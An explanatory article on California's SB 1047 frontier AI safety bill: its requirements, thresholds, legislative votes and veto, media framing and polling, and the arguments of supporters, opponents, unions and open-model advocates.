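# Public opinion and media framing in the debate over AI risk: California's SB 1047 and after

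## What SB 1047 proposed, and how framing and polls work

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass-casualty attacks and other very large harms. Its formal name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Between its introduction and the veto, companies, campaigners, journalists and pollsters described the 26-page bill in very different terms.

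### Why a state bill drew national attention

Congress had not passed a general AI safety law, and most leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are headquartered in California. A state law would therefore bind much of the American frontier AI industry.

States had already been filling the gap that Congress left. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts more than a dozen states with comprehensive privacy laws since 2018. Utah had required some generative AI systems to disclose that they are synthetic, and Colorado had required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Utah and Colorado laws deal with what AI systems produce or decide, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated how models are made, with duties that began before training. Kohler reports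 that SB 1047 caused more controversy than any other state effort on AI. The dispute soon spread beyond the state. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, Democratic members of Congress from California, criticized the bill, and OpenAI argued that national-security risks were a federal matter. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law in its place, and the bill included a preemption clause that would have let any such law override it.

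### Which harms the bill was meant to prevent

*SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill for a June 2024 hearing, opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. They list dangers ranging from deeper inequality to manipulation and misinformation to humans losing control of autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". People who say "AI risk" may mean any of these dangers, so it helps to name them separately.

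*Present harms are* those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, deepfakes, fraud and job loss. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, for instance from a biological weapon built with AI help or an attack on infrastructure. *Existential risk* is the narrower risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risk. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "critical harm" as any of the following, if a large model caused it or materially enabled it:

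- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a human did it;
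- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also did not count discrimination, deepfakes or lost jobs, unless they were as severe as the other items. The text does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". The third item comes closest to the fear of losing control, though $500 million of damage by a single runaway system is far less severe than human extinction.

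### Which developers it covered

The duties would have applied only to the developer of a "covered model". A model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that spent $40 million on training would have had no duties under these provisions, however capable its model was.

The bill also covered fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model by training it on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Anyone who spent less did not take on a developer's duties. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over the risks that modified copies of its model might pose.

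From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to update the computing thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not lower the dollar amounts, which the bill set and adjusted only for inflation, so the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover cheaper models.

### What the final text required

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse and write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to set out how the company would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. The company would have written the protocol itself, published a redacted copy and given the attorney general the full version on request. No state office would have had to approve it.

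The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training of the model, the model itself and any modified versions, but only those "controlled by the developer". Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model (in 2024 most people called these models open source). On a plain reading, the shutdown duty did not cover a copy running on someone else's computer, because the developer did not control it.

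Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

Starting in 2026, developers would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. The first statement would be due within 30 days after a model's release, so it would not work as a permit. Developers would have to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, to the attorney general within 72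 hours of learning of them.

The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees or contractors from telling the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that the company was breaking the law, or retaliate against them for doing so. The protection also covered warnings that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to count as a covered model and the company had broken no law. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It called for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the legislature funded it.

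The bill depended mostly on the phrase "reasonable care", which comes from negligence law and means roughly the care that a sensible person would take in the same position. Californians already owe one another a similar duty. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". A developer who took reasonable care would not have broken the bill's duty merely because a disaster happened. To decide whether a developer had done so, a court would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", which left much for judges to decide.

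The attorney general would enforce these requirements through civil suits. The largest fines would be a maximum of 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. These fines would apply only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases the attorney general could still ask a court for an order to comply, or for damages.

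### From introduction to veto

Secondary sources disagree about the votes, so the Assembly figure below comes from the California State Assembly's own record, the *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The other dates and counts come from the bill's official history, as reproduced on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Vote |
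|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| May 21 | The Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| August 15 | The Assembly's appropriations committee passes it with major amendments | 11–3 |
| August 28 | The Assembly passes the amended bill | 48–16 |
| August 29 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

On the night of the Assembly vote, Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg that the bill had passed 41–9. CalMatters (2024), a news site that covers state government, gave the count as 48–15, and Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave it as 49–15. The counts most likely differ because they were taken at different times. Forty-one votes is a bare majority of the 80-seat Assembly, enough for a reporter to safely say the bill had passed, and members may have added votes after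 that. The Journal lists all 64 voters by name.

The August 15 amendments changed the bill a good deal. Bustamante (2024), in a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, writes that Wiener made them in response to industry advice, and that they removed both a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. According to Kohler, changes during the bill's passage also replaced an earlier standard, "reasonable assurance", with reasonable care, and narrowed what the state could do before any harm had occurred. The official history lists ten amended versions between introduction and final passage, so a statement about SB 1047 can be true of the June text but false of the one that reached the governor. For example, a warning in July about perjury charges described a provision that was removed in August.

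Newsom said he objected to the bill because it singled out large models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. The legislature could have overridden his veto, but as KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills* explains, that takes a two-thirds vote in both houses and rarely happens. The bill had received 30 of 40 votes in the Senate, which would have been enough, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short.

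### Frames, agenda-setting and salience

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some aspects of it, and so suggests what the problem is and who should fix it. For example, SB 1047 would have required AI companies to assess their most powerful models before release. A supporter might describe this requirement as "safety testing", while an opponent might describe it as having to follow "orders from state bureaucrats".

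The first version focuses on the model. It presents the problem as a dangerous product and the remedy as a familiar kind of check, like those on cars and medicines. The company that runs the check hardly appears, and neither do the fines or the chance that a court will later find the company's judgment of the risk unreasonable. The second version presents the official as the problem. It doesn't explain what the assessment is looking for or indicate that the company designs its own tests. The phrase has some basis in the bill, since the Government Operations Agency was to issue binding rules for audits and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Whether that makes it a fair description is a separate dispute. A frame can have an effect through its choice of which facts to mention, even if it contains no false statements.

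Ordinary coverage involves the same choices, usually in less charged language. CalMatters led with a requirement to test AI systems "for potential harm". Wiener's office praised the bill before explaining what it does, writing of "common sense, first-in-the-nation safeguards".

*Agenda-setting* is the news media's influence on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. Suppose newspapers ran a story about the testing duty every day in August, with half of the stories favorable and half hostile. By the end of the month, readers might not support the duty any more than before, but they might have come to see AI law as an urgent issue for the state.

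*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A Californian could strongly favor safety testing but never think of it when choosing a governor, because rent or crime matters more to them. A politician would gain little from that voter by supporting testing and risk little by opposing it.

### What a poll can show about an obscure bill

A well-run poll of 1,000 people has a margin of sampling error of about three percentage points either way, which covers only the chance involved in choosing respondents. The bigger difficulty with a bill like SB 1047 is that few respondents have heard of it. The pollster has to describe it in two or three sentences, and most people will then give an opinion, but they are reacting to that description. Such a poll can show that voters like the idea of safety tests for powerful AI, or how they weigh it against a warning about lost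 jobs if the question includes one. It cannot show that they already had a view of the bill, that their view would survive a month of advertising from both sides, or that it would affect their vote. Two pollsters can honestly report opposite majorities in the same week if one question mentions "safety testing" and the other mentions "state bureaucrats".

Pollsters can measure opinion better by first asking whether respondents have heard of the bill, offering "don't know" as an answer, and giving each side's argument in words that side would accept. A *push question*, worded to move respondents toward one answer, mostly measures the effect of its wording. The most informative design is a *survey experiment*, which shows randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same bill. Because the groups are random, a gap between them larger than sampling error must come from the wording, and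 a larger gap shows that opinions were less firm.

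## The supporters' case: basic precautions against catastrophe

Supporters of SB 1047 generally argued that future AI models may help people kill on a large scale or cripple a power grid. The companies that build these models had already promised to test for such dangers, but supporters said competition would weaken those promises, so the state should turn them into law before a disaster happened. They usually added that the law would require very little of anyone, and their favorite phrase for it was "light touch".

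### Wiener and the three sponsors

Scott Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, five months before he introduced it, to collect early criticism. He recounts this in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), an open letter to two of the bill's main critics: Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

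Three organizations sponsored the bill, which in Sacramento means they helped shape it and lobbied for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, now called Encode, is a youth group founded by teenagers. Economic Security California Action is a progressive economic policy group.

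Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, tells part of its history on his blog Astral Codex Ten, mostly from anonymous sources on his own side. By his account, Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, came from outside the AI safety movement. It wanted the public to share in the benefits of AI, and it contributed CalCompute, the public computing cluster. "Apparently someone made some kind of deal", Alexander writes, and its proposals and the safety movement's became one bill. So the sponsors had different reasons for backing the bill even before the unions and actors joined them.

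### Turning promises into duties

Scientists made most of the argument that the danger was real. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, for research on the neural networks behind today's models. In August 2024 they wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders with Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) warned of attacks on infrastructure and of new weapons. The four expected the risks to grow as companies built AI agents that act without human direction. They admitted the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but saw "a real possibility" that some would emerge "within years, rather than decades".

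Hinton had trained an early version of the algorithms behind ChatGPT forty years earlier, and Wiener's office also quotes him as saying that nobody at the time, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would go. That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including reassuring ones, though we can't infer from it how likely a catastrophe is.

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that an AI "wakes up and kills everyone". It was enough, he said, to worry about hackers taking down critical infrastructure or someone designing a biological weapon. Both concerns matched the bill's list of critical harms.

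Some investors had dismissed even these risks as science fiction. Bengio and colleagues answered that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is the weakest argument in their letter, because a company that thinks a danger is imaginary still has to pay for the tests, the auditor and the lawyers, and it may fear that a court will disagree. They argue more convincingly that people can think testing for a disaster is worth the cost without being sure that one will happen.

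The supporters' second premise, that companies had already promised to do safety testing, was probably their most effective, because a company that has promised a test cannot easily call it impossible or ruinous. Leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Wiener told KQED that he was only asking them to "perform the safety testing that they have repeatedly and publicly committed to perform".

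William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, criticized the company for opposing the bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that developers had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements, and that the main difference was that they would now have to show the public they were keeping their word. They took OpenAI's opposition as a sign that its commitments were weak. That doesn't quite follow, because a company can intend to keep a promise and still not want a court to decide, after an accident, whether it kept it well enough.

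Supporters argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Wiener wrote that such commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". Bengio (2024) also pointed to competition in a Fortune op-ed, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He argued that a careful company loses ground if its rivals skip the tests, and that a legal duty would "level the competitive playing field". Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange the op-ed.

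Saunders and Kokotajlo offered evidence from inside one company. They wrote that OpenAI had:

- made departing staff sign away the right to criticize it, under threat of losing equity worth millions of dollars;
- allowed the release of GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures;
- claimed strict internal security despite a major breach;
- fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.

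Both men had left because they no longer trusted OpenAI, so they were hardly neutral. They agreed that none of these incidents had been catastrophic, but their concern was whether the company did what it said it would.

An even clearer example came up after the veto in *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, a Current Affairs interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and publicly promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power at the time. About a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, and Lovely cites a report that it never received its share. SB 1047 would not have made OpenAI keep the promise, though, because the bill did not tell companies how much to spend on safety research.

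### Why the supporters would not wait

The last step in the argument was about timing, and supporters repeatedly cited social media. "We blinked", Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, told Lovely, and "we are now still trying to pick up the pieces". The Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024) made the case at more length. The editorial board wrote that lawmakers were still trying to catch up on data privacy and online harm, and that Congress had let bills on both stall for years. The board would have preferred a federal law, but thought a California law could push Congress to act and serve as a backstop until it did.

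The board also answered eight members of Congress from California, who had urged Newsom to veto the bill and wanted lawmakers to focus on harms such as deepfakes in election ads. It agreed that there were "plenty of good bills" on those subjects, and saw no reason for those bills to rule out one about future harms.

Bengio and colleagues also thought states had an "indispensable role" because Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had recently weakened federal agencies. The Court had ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

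In September Herbert Lin made a less enthusiastic case in an op-ed for the Los Angeles Times (2024). He granted that the objections to the bill were "not frivolous" and that it would probably need further amendment, but he still wanted Newsom to sign it. He argued that a veto would signal that no regulation of AI was acceptable until a catastrophe happened. A reader could accept this argument and still think SB 1047 was a mediocre bill, which made it useful to a coalition trying to persuade a hesitant governor. But the argument depended on no better bill coming along soon.

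### How light was "light touch"?

Bengio and colleagues gave the phrase its most careful defense. They pointed out that the bill had no licensing system, that companies would assess their own risks, and that a catastrophe would not automatically make a company liable, all of which remained true of the final text. They also complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers".

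This position contains some tension. In his op-ed, Bengio praises the bill because it relies on companies to assess themselves, then writes in the next paragraph that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". Hinton signed the letter that called the bill "remarkably light-touch", but also told Wiener's office that California needed "legislation with real teeth". These statements are consistent if they mean that the law should impose few duties but make them enforceable. The company assesses its own work first, and then an auditor, the attorney general or a judge can disagree with the assessment. Someone who heard only "light touch" might not have expected the enforcement.

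Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, rejected the phrase. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he calls the bill "sweeping" and points to everything it contained besides liability, from audits to identity checks on data center customers. He notes that the public debate barely touched most of it.

Ball counted the bill's parts, while its supporters considered how much each part would require and how few companies it would affect. The supporters had a good case on those grounds. But their argument that companies had already promised to do these things applied much better to the testing and security measures than to the fines or the checks on data center customers.

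### Support from inside the industry

Elon Musk endorsed the bill on August 26, two days before the Assembly vote. His company xAI builds frontier models, so the bill stood to regulate him too. In a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he described the decision as "a tough call" but said he had argued for more than 20 years that governments should regulate AI like any other potentially risky product. Alexander thought Musk's support was especially valuable because opponents were describing the bill as the work of "nanny-state Democrats", which Musk clearly was not. Alexander also suspects that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI on safety, played a part in the endorsement.

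In September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks" and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such risks. The second claim mattered more coming from them than from a professor, because they knew how AI companies test models. Hinton signed, as did Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems.

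Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that 37 of the 113 people who had signed the statement supporting SB 1047 by then were defying employers that opposed the bill. The other 76 had left those companies or had never worked for them. The 37 were a tiny share of the companies' staff, so the statement isn't evidence of what most AI workers thought, but it does show that some who had something to lose were willing to sign.

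Anthropic itself, after winning amendments, concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance.

### Ordinary people against powerful companies

The arguments so far use a *public-safety frame*, in which the problem is a dangerous technology and the remedy is a precaution. Encode compared the bill to seatbelts and to the battery tests carmakers ran before selling electric cars. Supporters also used a *corporate-accountability frame*, in which the problem is that a few rich companies make decisions for everyone else and the remedy is public control.

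In the press release that Wiener's office sent out when the bill went to Newsom, Calvin said, "We will be safer with SB 1047", and Olle said it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power". A few weeks later, in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), she spoke of putting the public interest ahead of "corporate greed".

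Some supporters also raised concerns about corporate interests and unequal harm. Semafor reported that Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for its warnings about extreme risks from AI, told people not to confuse the interests of tech companies and investors with the public's. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice wrote in an op-ed that without safeguards the harms of AI would fall hardest on "vulnerable groups and young people like me".

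Wiener's language changed over the summer. In July he addressed Y Combinator and a16z as "respected, talented organizations" and asked them for amendments. He later called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations", though he still described the companies' voluntary commitments as admirable.

On the left, the second frame predated the bill. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a January cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Garrison Lovely (2024) complained that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that AI could kill everyone. Socialists usually wrote about discrimination and automation. Many researchers who studied those harms thought that talk of extinction exaggerated what AI products could do and distracted from the damage they were already doing.

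Lovely argued that this quarrel hid a more important one between "trillion-dollar companies" trying to make AI more powerful and profitable and civil society groups whose values often got in the way of profit. "In short, it's capitalism versus humanity", he wrote. He used the line again in September, in Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024). There he explained the opposition to SB 1047 by arguing that AI companies did not want liability for the harm their models caused and, since they could not say so, made other arguments.

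Nathan Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, had thought that most claims about AI were hype, partly because they came from people who had also oversold cryptocurrency. He changed his mind after using the tools. In an article that Alexander quotes at length, Robinson wrote that AI could help "rogue actors" engineer viruses worse than COVID, and that the public was at risk from "institutions over which we have no control". In a later interview with Lovely for Current Affairs, he argued that the state has to step in when the profit motive produces a huge risk.

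This helped the coalition by giving people on the left a familiar explanation for why safety promises fail: safety costs money, and the company does not bear most of the damage if something goes wrong. It also gave them a reason to support the bill even if they doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe. Someone who thought biological weapons were an unlikely threat could still want OpenAI and Google to answer to the attorney general.

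The two frames conflicted. "Light touch" was meant to reassure people that the law would barely affect companies, while "capitalism versus humanity" implied a serious defeat for them. Supporters could use both partly because they were talking to different audiences. The social media comparison suited either frame, and it remained in use after the bill failed. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), written to Newsom in support of a later AI safety bill, began with the harm that social media companies had done to young people.

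### Hollywood and the unions

Calvin said in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that the debate "did start as an intra-tech fight", but that by the end "that's not all this was". The allies that the sponsors listed after the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) included unions such as the Service Employees International Union, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions, as well as the National Organization for Women, the parents' group ParentsTogether and the Latino Community Foundation. The sponsors counted more than 4,000 people who called the governor's office in September, a respectable number for a technical bill but not a mass movement in a state of 39 million.

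The actors got the most attention. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, had gone on strike for 118 days in 2023, and the use of AI was among the hardest issues to settle. In September 2024 Newsom signed two bills the union wanted on digital replicas of performers. SB 1047 did not address replicas, but SAG-AFTRA wrote to him in support of it. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, the union had never before supported an AI bill that did not directly concern its industry.

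On September 24 more than 125 film and television figures, including Ava DuVernay, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes and Pedro Pascal, followed with an open letter. They thanked Newsom for the replica bills and told him that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". Their safety argument relied on the AI employees' statement about biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also asked him to stand up for everyone's wellbeing, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

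Unlike the professors, they could also appeal to Newsom as people who had backed him. "We are your supporters. We voted for you", they wrote. Some had campaigned for him when he faced a recall election in 2021, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

### Did the new allies care about catastrophe?

Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they would back anything that "hurts AI" because "they do not like AI". He regarded the AI safety movement as mostly pro-science and friendly to technology, and he worried that an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation would turn it into a general movement against AI. He hoped it would instead seek agreement on smaller measures, such as audits or whistleblower protection.

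He had some evidence. In a video supporting the bill, the comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing". Even Alexander concedes that SAG-AFTRA's letter reads as if the union were worried about voices and jobs and would support almost any bill against AI.

But Conover also said that the billionaires who run the industry "really are causing real risks they are not doing enough to prevent". That is a reason to want safety rules, and it is close to what Calvin had told KQED about not needing to believe in the Terminator. Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor who had helped negotiate the end of the strike, told The Verge that he was not afraid of AI and only wanted guardrails on it. A person in touch with the celebrities said that many had read the whole bill and had opinions about particular sections. Alexander adds that Joseph Gordon-Levitt,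 who also campaigned for the bill, had long belonged to the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI catastrophe is common.

Nobody surveyed the signatories, so there is no way to tell whether Conover or Gordon-Levitt was more typical. Ball's description surely fits only some of them.

Alexander replied more broadly that both camps had shifted. People who once worried only about a runaway superintelligence now also worried about terrorists using AI and about inequality. Socialists had suspected these people of exaggerating AI's dangers to advertise the technology, but then watched them fight some of the richest companies in the world. He acknowledged that the two groups agreed on little else, and hoped only that the left would now see people like him as "potential allies of convenience".

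## The opponents' case: innovation, startups and open models

Few of SB 1047's opponents said that AI should go unregulated. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" even as it asked Newsom for a veto in September. Opponents' main complaint was that the bill would hold companies that built general-purpose models responsible for what other people did with them. They predicted that companies would therefore stop publishing open models, that startups would suffer most, and that investment would leave California.

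### Tools and the people who use them

In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law Is Bad for Everyone*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued that regulators should set rules for risky applications and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a bomb. He thought it practically impossible for the builder of a large model to ensure that nobody would use it to cause $500 million of damage.

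Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, went further in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), arguing that "there should be zero liability at the model layer." He compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for every accident in a car that its driver had modified. Encode had used cars to argue the opposite, and the comparison fits the supporters' case somewhat better. Carmakers do not pay for every crash, but they have to meet safety standards, and courts can hold them responsible for a careless design. The final bill required "reasonable care", which is closer to those duties than to a guarantee that no harm will occur.

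The opponents had a stronger argument when they asked what reasonable care would require. Carmakers have standard crash tests, but Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener in a letter of August 7 that AI had no equivalent and that the science of AI safety was in its infancy (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The bill relied on guidance that industry and the federal standards institute had not yet written.

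Neil Chilson, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, thought this uncertainty could make AI less safe. Companies would have to guess what a court would later find reasonable, and their safest legal option would be to copy everyone else. New approaches to safety would then carry a legal risk, leading to an "AI Safety monoculture". His worry had some basis, because the bill required courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of similar developers.

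In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added that building biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks were already crimes. That is true, but criminal law mainly threatens the attacker, who may not expect to be caught or may not care. SB 1047 targeted companies that might be able to prevent the attack.

Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Democratic member of Congress from California, had a better alternative: federal rules on the physical tools that people need to make such weapons (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Such rules would work no matter which model had given the instructions, or whether the attacker had used AI at all. But they would do nothing about a cyberattack on a power grid, which doesn't require laboratory equipment.

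### What it would cost a startup

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) warned in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that compliance falls hardest on small teams. Large companies have what a16z called "armies of lawyers", while a startup has to hire outside counsel.

Wiener answered that startups would not have to comply, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a16z, even young AI companies routinely spent that much on training. Its evidence was that many of them had raised more than $100 million, but companies also spend the money they raise on staff, offices and failed experiments.

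The firm had a stronger argument about growth. It counted at least three existing models above the bill's computing threshold for fine-tuned models, up from none 16 months earlier. At that rate, a threshold that covered only the largest companies in 2024 might cover much smaller ones a few years later. The $100 million cost floor would have slowed this, because the same amount of computing tends to get cheaper over time.

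It was also unclear how to measure the cost. Midha asked whether earlier training runs, data and researchers' salaries would count. The final text based the cost on average cloud prices for computing, but eight trade and policy groups replied in a letter published by NetChoice (2024) that such an average was not easy to find because big customers negotiate their own discounts. A company near the cost threshold might not have known whether it was above or below it, though very few companies were near it in 2024.

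### Open models

The indirect effect on startups was a more serious worry. Most of them adapt a model that a larger company has published rather than train a frontier model themselves. One such model, Meta's Llama, had more than 300 million downloads by August 2024. Cole Roberts, who ran a healthcare AI company, told Newsom that the company could not do its work without open models.

A company that publishes its model's parameters can no longer watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. SB 1047 would still have required it to take reasonable care over the risks of modified copies. That duty would have been harder for an open developer to meet than for a closed one, and the easiest way to avoid the problem would have been to stop publishing, which Lofgren called "the natural response". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill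 This AI Bill* describes a June letter to Wiener in which Meta made a similar prediction about Llama.

Some opponents had no frontier model to protect. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) that open source had been "the fuel for small players getting in" for 25 years. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that researchers need open models to study AI safety itself.

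Supporters could reply that a developer should take more care before publishing a model because it can never take the model back. Lofgren conceded that the dangers of open models might one day justify such a precaution. She thought the evidence did not yet support it, and cited a federal report from July 2024 that advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them. She and Eshoo also doubted that a state could do much, because Californians could download models published by developers elsewhere.

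Wiener had tried to address some of these concerns by setting a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and limiting key requirements to models under the developer's control (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Neither change removed the duty of care that Meta feared.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, made the most specific forecast, telling The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. But three of the top six open models in a ranking he had helped devise were already Chinese, so Chinese developers were evidently catching up without the bill.

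### Would companies leave?

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Midha expected most startups to relocate. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote to Newsom that the company had already begun moving its offices out of the state.

a16z also pointed out that California had ranked ninth among the states for new tech businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost tech jobs since the year before. These figures covered the whole tech industry, and AI companies were doing much better. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he wrote that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California.

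Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the prediction a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians, wherever it was based. He also reminded an audience at Y Combinator that people in tech had said everyone would leave if California passed its 2018 privacy law. The state passed it, he said, and "that did not happen".

The two sides disagreed about the law as much as about economics. According to a16z, the bill's text never required a developer to have any connection with California, and courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. On that reading, a developer could escape the bill by moving out of the state. If Wiener was right, the bill would still apply to a developer that moved, unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

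Companies do sometimes give up customers because of regulation. Both a16z and Lofgren pointed out that Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from the European Union for this reason. This is better evidence than the employment figures, but it shows a company withholding a product, not moving its staff or investors.

### "Little Tech" goes to Sacramento

The bill passed the Senate in May with little resistance. By June 7 startup founders were organizing against it, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported. Two weeks later Y Combinator released a letter signed by more than 140 of them. They warned that the bill could "gravely harm" California's ability to keep its AI talent, and that developers might go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, a claim Wiener disputed.

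Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter "the voice of 'Little Tech'" and said it had "bubbled up" from founders in less than 48 hours, according to *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), an issue of Politico's California newsletter. The name was a clever choice because it gave people who distrusted Google and Meta a reason to oppose a bill aimed at the largest models. It presented the founders of small companies as the victims. Supporters described the dispute as ordinary people against Big Tech, so both sides now claimed to defend the weak against the same few companies.

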